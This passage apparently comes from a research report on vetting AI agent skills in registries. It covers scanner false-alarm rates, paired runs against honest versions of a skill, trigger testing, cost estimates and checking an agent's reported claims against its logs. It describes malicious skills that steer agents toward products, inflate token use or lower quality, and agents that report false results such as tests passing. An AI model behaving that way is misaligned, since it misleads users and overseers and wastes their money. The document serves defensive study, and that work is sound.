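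The full system's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 8.3% to about 0.14%, or one benign skill in 740, for half of the skills it flags to be malicious. Showing a rate that low would take a test on about 2,200 benign skills with no false alarms.

A registry could use a second scanner to check the flagged skills. If both scanners had the full system's error rates and their errors were independent, about 14% of the skills flagged by both would be malicious. In practice the share would probably be lower, because different scanners often raise false alarms over the same legitimate features. Access to credentials or local settings was a leading cause of false alarms for most of the scanners that Yang and colleagues examined.

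The registry could also show a warning instead of blocking the skill, so that a false alarm would do less harm. But users come to ignore warnings they see everywhere. Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector's results for 84,560 ClawHub skills, and it recommended against installing 45.8% of them.

### Checks after installation

Once a skill is in use, a tester can measure its effects on real work. The most direct way is to run the same tasks twice, once with the skill and once with an honest version of it. If the tester has to make the honest version by deleting the suspect passage, someone has to find that passage first. An LLM-based scanner can help find it, even if the scanner's verdicts are unreliable.

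A skill may also misbehave only under certain conditions. *SkillSentry* tests for this by running the same skill in two environments that differ only in one added resource, chosen because the skill's text suggests it could trigger the suspected behaviour. If the behaviour appears only when the resource is present, the resource is the trigger. Because both runs use the same skill, the comparison can't show whether an honest version would have done the work better or more cheaply.

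The number of paired runs needed depends on the harm. As calculated earlier, detecting strong steering towards an unusual product takes about ten runs, and detecting a ten-point fall in quality takes about 400. If token use varies as much as Bai and colleagues typically observed, detecting a 50% increase on one task takes about a dozen runs of each version, while detecting a 10% increase takes nearly 200 of each. Zheng and Chen used only three runs of each honest skill as a baseline, which is enough to recognise a fivefold increase but not a modest one.

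Their honest runs with GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $2.67 each on average. At that price, the tests would cost:

| What the tester wants to detect | Runs | Cost for one skill | Cost for 67,453 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong steering towards an unusual product | 10 | $27 | $1.8 million |
| A 50% increase in token use on one task | 24 | $64 | $4.3 million |
| A ten-point fall in quality | 400 | $1,070 | $72 million |

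Cheaper models, shorter tasks and discounts for repeated text would reduce these costs, while human grading would add to them. Reading the skills is far cheaper. At the prices Yang and colleagues used, skill-vetter would read all 67,453 skills for about $78 with Qwen3.6 and about $34,000 with GPT-5.4. It had a lower F1 with GPT-5.4 in their tests, so a more expensive model does not necessarily make a better scanner.

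Comparing an agent's report with its log needs no extra runs. A program can list the claims in the agent's final message, such as "all tests passed", and look in the log for the matching commands and results. The log has to come from the software that runs the agent, because a summary written by the agent could repeat a false claim. This comparison works well for tests, calculations in code and files the agent says it has read, but less well for checks the model can do without a tool.

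### Who could pay for the checks

A registry can test a skill once for everyone who installs it. It could start with the most popular skills and those an LLM-based scanner has flagged. But it has to guess which tasks and models people will use a skill with, and a new version of the skill can make an old result worthless. Publishers could pay for the tests, but a fee of $1,000 would drive away many of the people who share skills for free.

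Verifying a skill's capabilities doesn't rule out behavioural harm. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes labelling each skill as unverified, declared, tested or formal, and rejecting any label its signer has no authority to give. The agent's operator, or an automated testing system acting for the operator, would assign these labels before the agent starts. The highest level, formal, requires a machine-checked proof that the skill stays within its declared capabilities. The dishonest minutes skill could meet that standard because it only reads and writes files. To cover behavioural harm, a label would have to state which tasks the tester used and how the results compared with those of an honest version.

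The company that makes an agent may already have logs and token counts from many users, so it could compare tasks done with and without a skill at little extra cost. But people who install a skill may have harder tasks than those who don't, so a fair comparison would need users who agree to have the skill switched on and off at random. Logs can contain private documents, and many users would not want the company to analyse them. A company that charges by the token also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from the waste it would be looking for.

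Users know their own tasks best and can often recognise a good result, but few can afford hundreds of runs. A user could run a typical task a few times with and without a new skill, compare the token counts, and check one or two of the agent's claims against its log. That would reveal a large increase in cost or an obvious false claim, but probably not a small loss of quality. An employer has more reason to pay for a full test, because a $1,070 quality test costs about $2 per person if 500 employees will be given the skill.
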